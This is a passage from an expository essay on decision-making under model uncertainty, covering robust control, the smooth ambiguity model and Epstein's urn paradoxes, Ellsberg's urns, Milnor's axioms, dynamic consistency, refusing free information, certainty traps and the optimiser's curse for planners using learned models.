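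The new weights depend on the plan, so they are not beliefs. For C, the averse planner's adversary lowers model 3's weight to 0.13, because C does well under that model. Hansen and Sargent make the same point with their choice between two models. If the adversary can change the weights without penalty and a correct answer earns the same reward under both models, the worst weights in their example are 0.5 and 0.5. Halving the reward for the second model changes them to 0.22 and 0.78, though the evidence is the same. Hansen and Sargent still recommend examining the adversary's weights, because these show which errors in the prior would do the most damage.

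Hansen and Sargent borrowed this approach from robust control, a branch of engineering that has used relative entropy to limit an imagined adversary since the 1970s. The adversary there usually changes the probabilities within a single model, so the same formula penalises risk as well as ignorance. Suppose A yields 120 or nothing with equal probability under every model. An adversary who can change only the posterior leaves A's value at 60, but one who can change the probabilities of the two payoffs lowers it to 43 when a = 0.01.

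A planner can guard against both kinds of error, with a separate penalty for each. Equal penalties simplify the mathematics, because the planner can start from the posterior and treat both errors as changes to one joint distribution. But Hansen and Sargent consider equal penalties too restrictive for many problems, since a planner may trust each model's probabilities and still doubt the weights on the models.

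### Inside a step-by-step planner

*Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues, 2016) uses the exponential rule in a planner that works backwards from future rewards. For each action, the planner calculates the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state under every model, then combines the results with the exponential formula. The formula gives the worst case when the parameter β is minus infinity, the average when it is zero, and the best case when it is plus infinity. β is the coefficient a with the sign reversed.

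A second parameter limits how far the planner departs from a default way of acting, again by penalizing relative entropy. It represents limited computing time, and a low setting makes the planner's actions noisier. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that repeating the calculation always converges to the same values. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount of 0.9, their bound guarantees an error below 0.01 after 66 passes.

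The formula is convenient because the planner applies the rule at every step instead of once to the whole plan, but this also lets the adversary choose new weights each time. On the route over two bridges, exactly one bridge is closed, so the delay is certain to be 20 minutes, and applying the rule to the whole route gives that figure. Applied to each bridge separately, with even odds on which is closed and a coefficient of 0.1 per minute, the rule gives 14.3 minutes for each bridge and 28.7 for the route. At β = 0 the planner is neutral, but it still averages the models at each step, the same shortcut that gave the two-step plan a value of 0.25 instead of 0.41.

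Grau-Moya and colleagues tested the planner on a grid with a goal worth 1, holes worth −1 and "chance tiles" that push the agent in unpredictable directions. When its actions were precise, the pessimistic agent (β = −400) took the shortest route that avoided the chance tiles, while the optimistic agent (β = 400) took a narrow corridor across two of them. Agents with noisier actions kept to wider corridors, where a slip was less likely to put them in a hole, but the pessimist still avoided the chance tiles and the optimist still used them. With rewards this small, β = −400 is nearly the worst case and β = 400 nearly the best, so these runs tested only the ends of the range.

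In a second test, agents updated their beliefs over 300 steps, with β set to 0.2, 5 or 20. Agents with higher settings explored more, and this did not hurt their performance in the long run because β stops mattering once an agent has learned which model is true. Noisy actions also produced exploration, but they reduced performance permanently. The most optimistic agents could persist with bad plans, and the agent with β = 0.2 did best at the very start. All three settings were positive, so the test did not cover ignorance-averse learners.

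### Learning agents

In *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019) apply the exponential rule to a plan's whole expected return under each model, which avoids penalizing the plan twice for the bridges. They have self-driving cars in mind, where they consider the system nearly deterministic and attribute most of the uncertainty to not knowing the environment.

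Their first algorithm keeps a separate value for every state under every model. In each state it picks the action with the best exponential score across the models, then updates each model's value assuming the agent takes that action. Their second algorithm trains a neural network to choose actions, adjusting it gradually towards higher returns in simulated worlds drawn from the posterior. Each world influences the adjustment in proportion to exp(−a × expected return), so an averse agent learns mostly from the worlds where it is doing badly. These weights match the adversary's when averaged over the posterior.

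The first algorithm was tested on a grid where stepping into water costs 10 points and ends the run, with results averaged over about 100 experiments. Ignorance-seeking agents fell further short of the best neutral plan than averse and neutral agents, which did almost equally well and differed only slightly in how often they ended up in the water. The agents' ignorance shrank as they learned, so their attitude to it had less and less effect. The main measure was also average return, and an averse planner can at best match an ideal neutral one on that measure.

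In the other test, an investor decides when to cash in an option whose value roughly doubles or halves at each step, with an unknown chance of going up. The agent with a = 0.001 was overly cautious, while those with a = 0.01 and a = 0.1 behaved much like a neutral agent, even though the smallest coefficient should give the most nearly neutral behaviour. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis do not explain this, but they say that reducing the algorithm's variance is of the utmost importance. Noise in training is the most likely cause. Their results therefore don't show that an averse exponential rule helps a learning agent.

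### Separating belief from attitude

For Klibanoff and colleagues, the main advantage of their model is that it separates what a person believes from how the person feels about ignorance. The posterior expresses the beliefs and φ the attitude. The worst-case rule mixes the two, so if one planner considers more models than another, the list of models doesn't show whether it has less information or is more cautious. With a separate φ, an economist can ask how a contract would change if an employee became more averse to ignorance than the employer while both kept the same beliefs. A designer could also measure an attitude in one task and use it in another.

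Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, objected with a thought experiment about two urns. A third of the balls in the first urn carry the label r, and the rest carry b or g in an unknown mixture. Someone draws a ball from it, and the label determines the contents of the second urn:

- r: one red ball, one blue and one green
- b: one red ball and two blue
- g: one red ball and two green

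Someone who dislikes ignorance should prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, since the chance of red is one third whatever the label. For the same reason they should prefer a bet on r to a bet on b, and a bet on "b or g" to a bet on "r or g". Epstein treats the three possible contents of the second urn as the models, so a bet on a label is a bet on which model is true. Klibanoff and colleagues assume that people rank such bets by ordinary expected utility. Under that assumption, preferring r to b means that r is more likely than b, and preferring "b or g" to "r or g" means the opposite. Their model therefore rules out aversion to ignorance about the first urn, although people know less about that urn than about the second.

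Epstein then adds the information that at least a third of the b and g balls are b and at least a third are g. This reduces ignorance, so a bet on blue should become more attractive. But b and g are still equally likely by symmetry, so the probabilities of the three models have not changed. If φ is a fixed trait of the person, the bet's value cannot change either. φ would have to change with the information to fit the intuitive choice, and Epstein concludes that nobody can justify measuring φ with urns and then using it to explain share prices.

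Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012) reply in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* that Epstein chose the wrong list of models. They argue that only the mixture in the first urn is unknown, so each possible mixture should be a model, and both draws are then chance within it. Their example has six balls, two labelled r and the rest either b or g, which leaves five possible mixtures. In their version, the extra information is that there is at least one b and at least one g, which rules out two of the five.

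The table compares the two lists for bets that pay 100, using the square root as the attitude function and equal weights on the models.

| Bet | Epstein's three models | Five mixtures | Three mixtures left by the extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Blue | 21.6 | 31.2 | 32.7 |
| Label r | 11.1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Label b | 11.1 | 25.2 | 31.8 |

With the mixtures as models, a single φ produces every choice that Epstein considers natural. The planner prefers r to b by a wider margin than red to blue, and the extra information makes blue more attractive. If someone revealed that the first urn held two balls of each kind, only one model would remain and blue would be worth 33.3, the same as red. On Epstein's list, blue would stay at 21.6 even though the only remaining uncertainty would be the draw itself.

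Epstein had anticipated this defence and objected that anyone who may redraw the list of models after an awkward result can never be wrong. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that they choose the list by a rule that doesn't depend on the result: it must be detailed enough to express all the information the person has. With this answer the model avoids the paradox, but the table shows that the same φ gives the bet on blue a value of 21.6 or 31.2, depending on what the designer counts as a model and what as chance. An attitude measured in one task will carry over to another only if the designer separates models from chance in the same way in both.

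### Hedging between unrelated unknowns

In Epstein's second thought experiment, different people fill two urns with red and blue balls, without contact with each other. A person can bet on red from either urn or toss a coin to choose between the two bets. Epstein thinks the coin has no value, because uncertainty about one urn does not offset uncertainty about the other.

Suppose the chance of red in each urn is either 20 or 80 percent, with equal probability. With a prize of 100 and the square-root curve, each bet is worth 45.0. The coin toss has an expected payoff of 20, 50 or 80, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, so it is worth 47.5. A worst-case planner values all three options at 20. Klibanoff and colleagues defend the higher value as ordinary diversification, since it is unlikely that both urns are bad. They cite an experiment by Robin Cubitt, Gijs van de Kuilen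 and Mukerji, which found that people averse to ignorance tend to prefer the coin toss.

The same arithmetic can make a planner prefer a coin toss to either plan. With a = 0.01, tossing a coin between A and B is worth 75, 65 and 30 under the three models, and its knowledge equivalent is 61.4, higher than that of either plan alone. But if the coin selects B, the planner will prefer to switch to A, because B by itself is worth less. The designer must either make the planner follow the result of the toss or leave such mixtures out of its options.

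### Recovering both from choices

Epstein also pointed out that choices between ordinary plans might not be enough to determine the beliefs and φ separately. Klibanoff and colleagues had relied on bets about which model is true, and people rarely get to make such bets. Denti and Pomatto, in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, show how to determine both without these bets, provided that some observation would reveal the true model. Opening the urn would reveal it, and so would an endless series of tosses for a coin of unknown bias.

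Denti and Pomatto look for events that obey the sure-thing principle. For such an event, the person's preference between two plans if it happens doesn't depend on what the plans would yield if it doesn't. When someone is not neutral about ignorance, these are the events that carry information about which model is true. The person's choices therefore reveal which unknowns they regard as the source of ignorance, and an economist doesn't have to supply the list of models. In Denti and Pomatto's example, an official faces a new virus, and epidemiologists disagree about which factors determine its spread. The official's choices would show which of those factors the official treats as the open question.

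They prove that the choices then determine the beliefs uniquely and φ up to a change of units, except for a neutral person, whose choices reveal only the predictive probabilities.

This answers Epstein's worry about uniqueness for the cases the theorem covers. The proof assumes that no single model has positive probability, as with a coin whose bias could be any number between 0 and 1. A planner with three models, or an ensemble of ten, violates that assumption, so the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could work out the planner's beliefs and attitude from its choices alone.

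## Is it rational to treat model uncertainty unlike ordinary risk?

A designer can adjust the curvature of the attitude function to get any attitude from worst-case to best-case. Many Bayesians hold that only a linear function, which averages over the models, is rational. They rely largely on the sure-thing principle, which people tend to accept when they hear it but violate when they bet on Ellsberg's urns.

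### Ellsberg's urns

Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Urn II holds 50 of each. A bet on a colour pays 100 if a ball of that colour is drawn. Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, reports the answers that people typically gave when asked informally. They didn't mind which colour they bet on within an urn, but for either colour, most preferred to bet on Urn II. A small minority preferred Urn I for both colours.

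No probability fits either pattern. Someone who prefers red from Urn II seems to think red has less than a 50 percent chance in Urn I. If they also prefer black from Urn II, they seem to think the same about black. But every ball is red or black, so the two chances must add up to 100 percent.

The urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or green, produces the same conflict:

| Bet | Red ball | Black ball | Green ball | Chance of winning |
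|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or green | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or green | 0 | 100 | 100 | 2/3 |

According to Ellsberg's *Abstract of Risk, Ambiguity, and The Savage Axioms*, people most commonly prefer red to black, and "black or green" to "red or green". The first preference makes sense for someone who expects fewer than 30 black balls, and the second for someone who expects more than 30.

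Ellsberg found that none of the familiar decision rules produced this pattern, although the choices were deliberate and orderly. Wald's worst-case rule, for example, ranks all four bets equally if we apply it to the payoffs themselves, because each bet has a worst payoff of 0. The rule does produce the pattern if we first average over the draw and then take the worst case over the possible mixtures. Red is then worth 33.3 and black 0, while "black or green" is worth 66.7 and "red or green" 33.3. So the common choices fit a planner that treats ignorance about the mixture differently from the risk of the draw.

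A bettor who may choose the colour in Urn I can make the chance of winning exactly one half, whatever the urn contains, by tossing a fair coin and betting on red for heads and black for tails. There is then no reason to pay extra for Urn II. Ellsberg mentions that Howard Raiffa's students could use this method in some of Raiffa's experiments, and he sets up the urns so that nobody can. It needs two bets that fail under opposite models, and a planner often has no such pair. In the three-plan example, choosing between A and B by coin toss still leaves the planner worse off if model 3 is true.

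### The argument from the sure-thing principle

The bets on red and black both pay nothing if the ball is green. "Red or green" and "black or green" are the same two bets with the green payoff raised to 100. Under the sure-thing principle, a shared payoff cannot affect a choice, so anyone who prefers red to black must also prefer "red or green" to "black or green". Savage wrote that no other principle of choice "finds such ready acceptance", except perhaps the assumption that people can rank their options.

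The usual argument for accepting it considers each case separately. Suppose you would choose red over black if you knew that the ball was not green. If you knew it was green, you wouldn't care, because both bets would pay the same. You therefore have a reason to choose red in one case and no reason against it in the other, so you should choose red before you know which case you are in.

The averse side objects to the last step. The green payoff exactly makes up for any shortage of black balls in "black or green", so that bet wins with 60 balls under every mixture, but it has no such effect on "red or green". Comparing the bets one case at a time misses this difference. The neutral side replies that only one ball is drawn, and a payoff on green doesn't help someone who has drawn red. Much of the dispute is about whether only the eventual payoff matters. If so, the neutral reply is right. If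 it also matters how far a plan depends on a guess about the model, payoffs in different cases can hedge one another, and the principle is too strong.

To get from the sure-thing principle to averaging, Savage also needs to assume, among other things, that the planner can rank any two plans and that its rankings never form a cycle. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, follows Truman Bewley and others in rejecting this premise. If a planner has several reasonable priors, one plan may be better under some of them and worse under others, and the planner may have no honest way to rank the two. Savage's defenders can answer that the planner has to choose anyway, and that using one of the reasonable priors to fill the gaps in its ranking is at worst arbitrary.

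Another premise is that the size of the prize doesn't affect which event you prefer to bet on. The worst-case rule satisfies it, but the exponential rule does not. Suppose one event has a known chance of 30 percent, and another has a chance of either 20 or 50 percent, both equally likely. For a prize of 1, little is at stake, so a planner with an aversion coefficient of 0.05 values the bet on the unknown event at about 0.35 and prefers it to the known one, worth 0.30. For a prize of 100, the same planner values the unknown bet at 29.8 and chooses the known one, worth 30. An averse planner would defend this switch because more depends on the guess when the prize is larger.

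Nobody in this debate objects to the remaining premise, that a planner should reject a plan if another is at least as good in every case and better in some. Ellsberg explains that these premises let an observer infer from a person's bets how that person ranks events by likelihood. With a few technical conditions, the ranking can be expressed as probabilities, and the person maximises expected utility. If the person also respects what all the models agree on, this amounts to averaging over the models.

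### Choosing with no probabilities at all

Savage's argument says nothing about where the probabilities come from, and a planner may have no good ones. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, studied choices of this kind by comparing rules against a list of axioms. One was the equal-weight average, named after Laplace, which gives every model the same probability. The others were the worst case, minimax regret and a rule that Leonid Hurwicz had proposed that February. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) describes Hurwicz's score as a weighted average of a plan's best and worst values:

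K(π) = h × best value + (1 − h) × worst value

In the three-plan example, this rule chooses C if h is above one third and A if it is below. It never chooses B, the plan with the highest model average.

All four rules rank every plan, treat the models alike, and prefer a plan that is better under every model. They part on four other requirements:

| Requirement | Equal weights | Worst case | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
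|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new plan doesn't change how the old ones rank | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Adding the same amount to every plan under one model changes nothing | yes | no | no | yes |
| Splitting a model into identical copies changes nothing | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A coin toss between two equally good plans is no worse than either | yes | yes | no | yes |

Minimax regret fails the first requirement, as its switch from A to C showed. Hurwicz's rule can score the coin toss below both of the plans it chooses between. Suppose there are three models, and one plan is worth 100 under model 1, another is worth 100 under model 2, and both are otherwise worth nothing. A toss between them is worth 50 under models 1 and 2 and nothing under model 3, so it has the same worst value as either plan but a lower best value.

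A fault of the worst-case rule is that adding the same amount to both plans under one model can reverse its choice. In an example from Puppe and Schlag (2006), *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, one plan is worth 0 under the first model and 20 under the second, and the other is worth 1 and 10. The rule picks the second plan, whose worst value is higher. If both plans gain 100 under the first model, their worst values become 20 and 10, and the rule picks the first plan, though the differences between the plans are unchanged. They also consider the case where every possible payoff under one model is lower than every possible payoff under another, as might be true of a recession and a boom. The worst-case rule then compares plans only by their payoffs in the recession, and it ranks plans that tie there as equal, however much they differ in a boom. Puppe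 and Schlag show that in this case Milnor's axioms no longer single out the worst-case rule and would equally permit a rule that ignores the recession.

No rule can meet every requirement in the table. Suppose plan X is worth 8 under model 1 and 2 under model 2, while plan Y is worth 1 and 7. If the models are interchangeable and adding new plans doesn't change how existing plans rank, the planner can rearrange X's values as 2 and 8, then subtract 1 from both plans under model 1 and 7 from both under model 2. X is left with 1 under each model and Y with 0, so X must be better. Repeating these steps always ranks plans by their equally weighted averages, which are 5 for X and 4 for Y. But equal weights fail when a model is duplicated, because the ranking can change. If model 2 becomes two identical copies, X is worth 8, 2 and 2, and Y is worth 1, 7 and 7. The averages are now 4 for X and 5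 for Y, so Y ranks higher.

Critics consider this a decisive objection to equal weights, because the list of models is often arbitrary. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, the source of the last example, argues that the objection is too strong, because any rule that ignores copies of models must give up something else that seems obvious. In his argument, one plan is worth (2, 1) under two models and another is worth (1, 2). If the models are treated alike, the plans are equally good. If copies don't matter, splitting the second model into two copies makes (2, 1, 1) as good as (1, 2, 2). Relabelling the models makes (1, 2, 2) as good as (2, 2, 1). So (2, 1, 1) is as good as (2, 2, 1), even though the latter is better under one model and no worse under the others.

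The same steps explain why the worst-case rule and Hurwicz's rule ignore a plan's intermediate values. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* recounts Hurwicz and Kenneth Arrow's proof that a planner who treats all models alike and disregards duplicate models can consider only a plan's best and worst values.

If a planner with a posterior splits a model with a weight of 0.2 into two copies, each copy gets 0.1 and the average stays the same. A weighted average then meets all four requirements in the table, so Milnor's results favour averaging when the weights can be trusted. An ensemble is closer to Milnor's problem because its members all count equally. Two near-identical members double the influence of one view, which is right if they are fair samples from the posterior and wrong if they match only because they had similar training.

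### A planner that reverses its own plan

Puppe and Schlag point out that the independence axiom, a relative of the sure-thing principle, can also be read as requiring a planner to make the same choice before and after an event that doesn't bear on the choice. Ignorance-averse planners can break this rule, as the 90-ball urn shows.

Suppose the urn contains 0, 30 or 60 black balls, with equal probability, and the planner must choose between "red or green" and "black or green". Someone then draws a ball and says only that it isn't green. This is more likely if the urn contains more black balls, so the probabilities of 0, 30 and 60 black balls change from 1/3 each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

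| Bet | Average before | Worst case before | Average after | Worst case after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red or green | 66.7 | 33.3 | 50 | 33.3 |
| Black or green | 66.7 | 66.7 | 50 | 0 |

A worst-case planner chooses "black or green" but would switch to the other bet after learning that the ball isn't green. This news isn't surprising, and the two bets would have paid the same if the ball had been green. The planner lacks what economists call dynamic consistency or time consistency. The exponential rule has the same problem. With a coefficient of 0.05, it values "black or green" at 66.7 and the other bet at 51.3 before the news, but at 31.0 and 41.9 after it.

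Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, note that a trader can usually exploit such a planner. Suppose the planner holds a bet on "red or green". It will pay 10 to exchange this for a bet on "black or green". If the ball is green, both bets pay the same, so the planner has lost 10. If it learns that the ball isn't green, it pays another 10 to change back, and so has lost 20 and holds its original bet. A neutral planner would not pay for either exchange.

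The trader's scheme works only on a planner that doesn't foresee its own reversal, because one that does can refuse the first exchange. Other methods remove the reversal itself, but each has a drawback.

### Working backwards

One repair is to apply the cautious rule afresh at every step and work backwards from the end. Lin, Ren and Zhou (2021), in *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, do this for a planner that updates its posterior p as it goes. In terms of reward, the value of state s is

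Kₜ(s, p) = max over actions of ρₚ( E[reward + Kₜ₊₁(s′, p′) | m] )

For each model m, the planner computes the expected reward plus the value of the next state s′ with the updated posterior p′. The rule ρ, such as CVaR, then combines these numbers into one. If ρ is replaced by the mean, this is Bayes-adaptive planning. The planner never has a reason to depart from its plan, because it evaluates each later choice in the same way it will when it reaches that choice.

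In the urn example, working backwards makes the planner consistent but leads it to undervalue a bet with known odds. Let ρ be the mean over the worst quarter of the posterior. After the news, "black or green" is worth 16.7 and "red or green" 33.3. Working backwards gives the same values at the start, so the planner chooses "red or green" throughout. But it values "black or green" at only 16.7, even though that bet has a known two-thirds chance of winning. The worst-case rule values it at 0. The calculation counts uncertainty about the mixture twice, once by treating green as unlikely and again by treating black as unlikely. No single mixture makes both unlikely, because less green means more black.

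Lin and colleagues prove that a plan's estimated cost is at least as high under their nested CVaR as under a single CVaR applied to the total. They present this as a benefit, but it shows only that the nested rule is more cautious, not that the resulting plans turn out better. The nested rule is also hard to compute, because the posterior becomes part of the state and the number of functions needed to describe the values grows exponentially with the number of steps. Lin and colleagues therefore use an approximation that keeps the number of functions fixed.

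For the worst-case rule, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed that the problem disappears exactly when the set of models is rectangular, the same condition that makes robust decision processes manageable. In the urn, the chance of green would have to vary independently of the chance of red given that the ball isn't green. The first could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the second anything from 1/3 to 1. But a set containing all these combinations lets the overall chance of red be anything from 1/9 to 1, even though everyone knows it is 1/3.

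Savochkin and colleagues prove a similar result for the smooth ambiguity formula with an averse curve. No conflict arises if all of the ignorance, or none of it, is about which news will arrive. Otherwise, avoiding conflict requires that the curve be exponential and that the ranking of plans after each piece of news not depend on how likely that news was. The urn doesn't meet the second condition because the mixtures that make "not green" likely are the ones with the most black balls.

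### Keeping to the first plan, or expecting to change it

A planner can instead work out its whole plan at the start and stick to it. In the urn example, it keeps "black or green" after hearing that the ball isn't green. A program can easily do this by storing the plan and following it, but replanning at every step would undo the commitment.

The planner's choice now depends on what a green ball would have paid, even though green has been ruled out. If green had paid nothing from the beginning, the same planner would have chosen red over black and kept to red, though it would now have the same beliefs and face the same two bets. Savochkin and colleagues call the principle it breaks consequentialism, and compare the fault to being swayed by how someone words a question. A defender of commitment can say that the planner is keeping a protection it chose for good reasons, but half of that protection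 was the payment on green, which is no longer possible.

The third possibility is to accept that preferences will change and plan around it. Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases*, call such a decision maker sophisticated. It considers only strategies it will be willing to follow at every step. This protects it from the trader, but it still has a reason to avoid information.

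### Paying not to know

If the sophisticated planner can decide whether to learn if the ball is green before it chooses a bet, it will prefer not to know. Once informed, it would take "red or green" whenever the ball isn't green, and the two bets pay the same when it is green. Learning is therefore equivalent to holding "red or green", which is worth 33.3 to the planner now. If it stays uninformed, it can hold "black or green", worth 66.7, so it would pay up to 33.3 not to be told.

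A planner who is neutral toward model uncertainty would never have a reason to refuse free information. I. J. Good proved that someone who maximises expected utility under their own prior can always expect to do at least as well with free information as without it, because at worst they can ignore it.

*When Ignorance is Bliss* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) gives a case in which information that looks relevant leads a doctor who guards against the worst case to do worse. The doctor must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis, and then learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some neighbourhoods, but the doctor has no idea which. Suppose the overall chance of tuberculosis is one third and the only aim is to be right. Without the address, the doctor says flu and is wrong one time in three. With the address, the chance of tuberculosis could be anything from 0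 to 1, because any link between address and disease is possible. To minimise the worst-case chance of error, the doctor then tosses a coin and is wrong half the time.

This happens whichever neighbourhood the patient comes from. Statisticians call it dilation, because the range of probabilities widens whatever is observed. Grünwald and Halpern prove that if the doctor chooses a policy in advance, the one with the best worst case is to always say flu. So the mistake is to apply the worst-case rule again after learning the address. They also say it is unclear whether the worst case is the right standard here, and that Teddy Seidenfeld, who had studied related examples, argues it is not.

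Averaging also has a weakness in this example, because many people choose a flat prior for convenience without believing it. Suppose there are two neighbourhoods, the overall chance of tuberculosis is 45 percent, and the doctor gives equal weight to every possible link between address and disease. At first the address makes no difference. But if one earlier patient from the same neighbourhood had tuberculosis, Grünwald and Halpern's formula raises the new patient's chance to 52 percent, which changes the diagnosis. If address and disease are unrelated, the doctor would have done better to ignore the address. Good's theorem does not rule this out, since it guarantees an improvement only in expectation under the prior.

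### Certainty traps

An averse planner may also decline to experiment. Battigalli and colleagues study someone who uses the smooth ambiguity formula, repeatedly faces the same decision, and learns only from the results of their own actions. This person can learn which model is right only from actions whose odds differ between models, and those are the actions that aversion counts against. Aversion therefore makes people more likely to end up in what Battigalli and colleagues call "certainty traps".

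The choice between plans A and C shows how strong the effect can be. Compared with running A for N rounds, trying C once and then keeping the better plan loses 20 points under model 1, breaks even under model 2, and gains 40 points per round under model 3. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average gain is 8N − 10, so a neutral planner experiments if there are at least two rounds. A planner that applies the exponential rule to the total experiments only if

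0.5 exp(20a) + 0.3 + 0.2 exp(−40aN) < 1

The last term on the left shrinks towards zero as N grows, but the first doesn't change. If a is above about 0.017, the planner never tries C, however many rounds remain. With 100 rounds to go, it gives up an average gain of 790 points to avoid a 50% chance of losing 20 points.

Its beliefs won't change either, because running A gives it no new information. Battigalli and colleagues prove that learning typically ends this way. The person settles on an action that is best given their final beliefs, and those beliefs fit everything that the action reveals, but may still be wrong about the actions the person has stopped taking.

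Neutral planners can also fall into such traps, as did the one that gave model 3 less than a 3 percent chance. Aversion to model uncertainty traps planners under a wider range of beliefs. Giving up 790 points to protect 20 seems a clear mistake, though the same caution could be right where a trial might do permanent harm.

### A defect or a reasonable response?

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein collected these difficulties in a 2009 critique. Nehring's reply presents their challenge as a dilemma. If models of ambiguity aversion only describe what people do, then the common choices are one more of the many anomalies psychologists have found. It is then odd for economists who use these models to assume that the same people are perfectly rational about everything else. If the models are supposed to describe rational choice, their defenders have to explain why a rational person would reverse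 plans and avoid information.

One answer is to accept the difficulties that come with aversion to ambiguity. Marciano Siniscalchi, whom Savochkin and colleagues quote, says that a modeller can "pick any two out of three" from consistency over time, indifference to what can no longer happen, and full freedom in the attitude to ambiguity. Nehring adds that if aversion to ambiguity is rational, then the difficulties are real features of acting under ignorance and people will have to get used to them. Our ideas about how beliefs should change come from probability theory, so we can't use them to settle whether anything else is reasonable.

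But Nehring agrees with the critics that dropping the sure-thing principle and adding a taste for known odds permits Ellsberg's choices without explaining them. The same choices could come from poor arithmetic, or from liking one source of chance more than another. Nehring wants an account in which ignorance is a reason for the choice, and proposes robustness. A choice is robust if a planner can endorse it without pretending to know which of several reasonable priors is right.

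The illustration is Pascal's wager with many rival gods. A secular life is worth −10 if any god exists and 0 if none does. A life of faith is worth 9 if its god exists, −11 if another does and −1 if none does. With only one possible god, faith is better if that god's probability is above 5 percent. If there are more than twenty equally credible gods and at most one exists, they cannot all have a probability above 5 percent. Picking a faith at random is then worse than a secular life whatever the truth is. Some prior supports each faith, but anyone who acts on that prior is favouring one god for no reason. Nehring concludes that the secular life is the robust choice. Hurwicz's rule picks a faith unless nearly all the weight is on the worst case. Minimax regret also picks a faith.

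The drawback is that adding or removing options can change which choice is robust. Nehring accepts this because robustness is a property of endorsing one option from a particular set, not a measure of how good that option is. Requiring a fixed ranking leads to a form of the worst-case rule, which Nehring calls only "semi-rational".

This seems a better defence of caution than an appeal to taste. It justifies departing from averaging by the lack of reasons to prefer any one prior, so the case for departing weakens as evidence comes in. It also doesn't justify a planner that has good frequencies for its models and still penalizes plans for model uncertainty. Such a planner would have the disadvantages shown in the urn examples without any benefit, because the only benefit is a feeling of safety, which a program doesn't have.

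### What experiments on people can show

An experimenter can test the rules against one another by changing the share of red balls until a person is indifferent between two bets, as Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve did. The rules predict different points of indifference:

| Rule | Red against black | "Red or green" against "black or green" |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33 percent red | 33 percent red |
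| Hurwicz, 0.3 on the best case | 23 percent red | 41 percent red |
| Worst case | 0 percent red | 50 percent red |

The sure-thing principle requires the two figures to be equal, so the gap between them measures how far someone departs from it. A single choice at 33 percent can't measure this, because someone with a slight preference for known odds would choose the same way as someone who looks only at the worst case. Equal figures don't prove that someone averages over the models, since Hurwicz's rule with equal weight on the best and worst cases also gives 33 percent both times.

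Other experiments use two-stage lotteries with known odds to study why people choose as they do. Suppose a fair coin decides whether you draw from a bag in which every ticket wins or one in which none does. Your chance of winning is one half, and treating the lottery as a plain 50 percent chance is called reducing it. Epstein notes that in Kyoungwon Seo's version of the smooth model, only people who fail to reduce such lotteries can be averse to ambiguity, and that a 2007 experiment by Yoram Halevy gives this connection some support.

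This connection is a problem for defenders of ambiguity aversion. In a two-stage lottery everyone knows the odds of each bag, so people can't be marking it down because they distrust the prior. If the same people mark down both the lottery and the unknown urn, they may do so because they dislike two-step uncertainty or have trouble with the arithmetic. Epstein calls failure to reduce such lotteries to their overall odds "arguably a mistake", but considers ambiguity aversion at least plausible as a norm.

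Explaining why people avoid the unknown urn does not rule out a good reason for avoiding it. People may avoid it because of muddled arithmetic, while a designer with a doubtful posterior has sound grounds for caution. Nor would averaging be right just because everybody did it. Urns are also a mild form of ignorance, because the list of possible mixtures is complete. Hansen and Sargent separate doubt about the prior over a list of models from the worry that the models themselves are wrong, and we can learn little about how people handle that worry from bets on an urn with known colours.

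The choices people make after reflection are better evidence about rationality. Savage defended the axioms as rules that people would want to follow, and would correct their choices to fit. Ellsberg replied that many otherwise reasonable people don't want to follow them here, even on reflection. Raiffa thought such people need more practice with the axioms. If careful people kept their choices after working through the reversed bet and the refused information, that would count against the sure-thing principle as a rule they would want to follow. Giving the choices up would suggest that they had made a mistake by their own standards.

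## Does planning on a learned model need pessimism?

A planner that rejects ignorance aversion as a principle can still have a practical reason for caution, because a program that searches many plans tends to choose ones that its model overrates. This tendency is called overoptimisation, and many engineers conclude from it that planning on a learned model needs some built-in pessimism. Neutral theorists reply that a correct posterior already removes the error, so extra caution only loses value. Their arithmetic is right, but it assumes a better posterior than most planners have.

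### The optimiser's curse

Suppose ten plans have true values that follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The planner's estimate of each value adds an independent error from the same distribution, so the estimates have a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of ten draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best estimate averages 2.18. Half the variance in the estimates is error, so on average half of the best estimate is error too, and the true value of the plan that looks best averages only 1.09.

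Choosing the plan with the highest estimated value biases that estimate upward, even if each estimate was unbiased beforehand, because a plan is more likely to rank first if its error is positive. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the bias's name to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. The overestimate shrinks as the plans' true values move further apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to their original figures.

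The overestimate grows with the amount of search. With 1,000 plans instead of ten, the highest estimate averages 4.58, and the chosen plan is worth 2.29 on average. The extra search raises the chosen plan's value from 1.09 to 2.29, but it also raises the overestimate from 1.09 to 2.29.

A Bayesian planner corrects each estimate before comparing them. If the prior mean is zero,

posterior mean = estimate × variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

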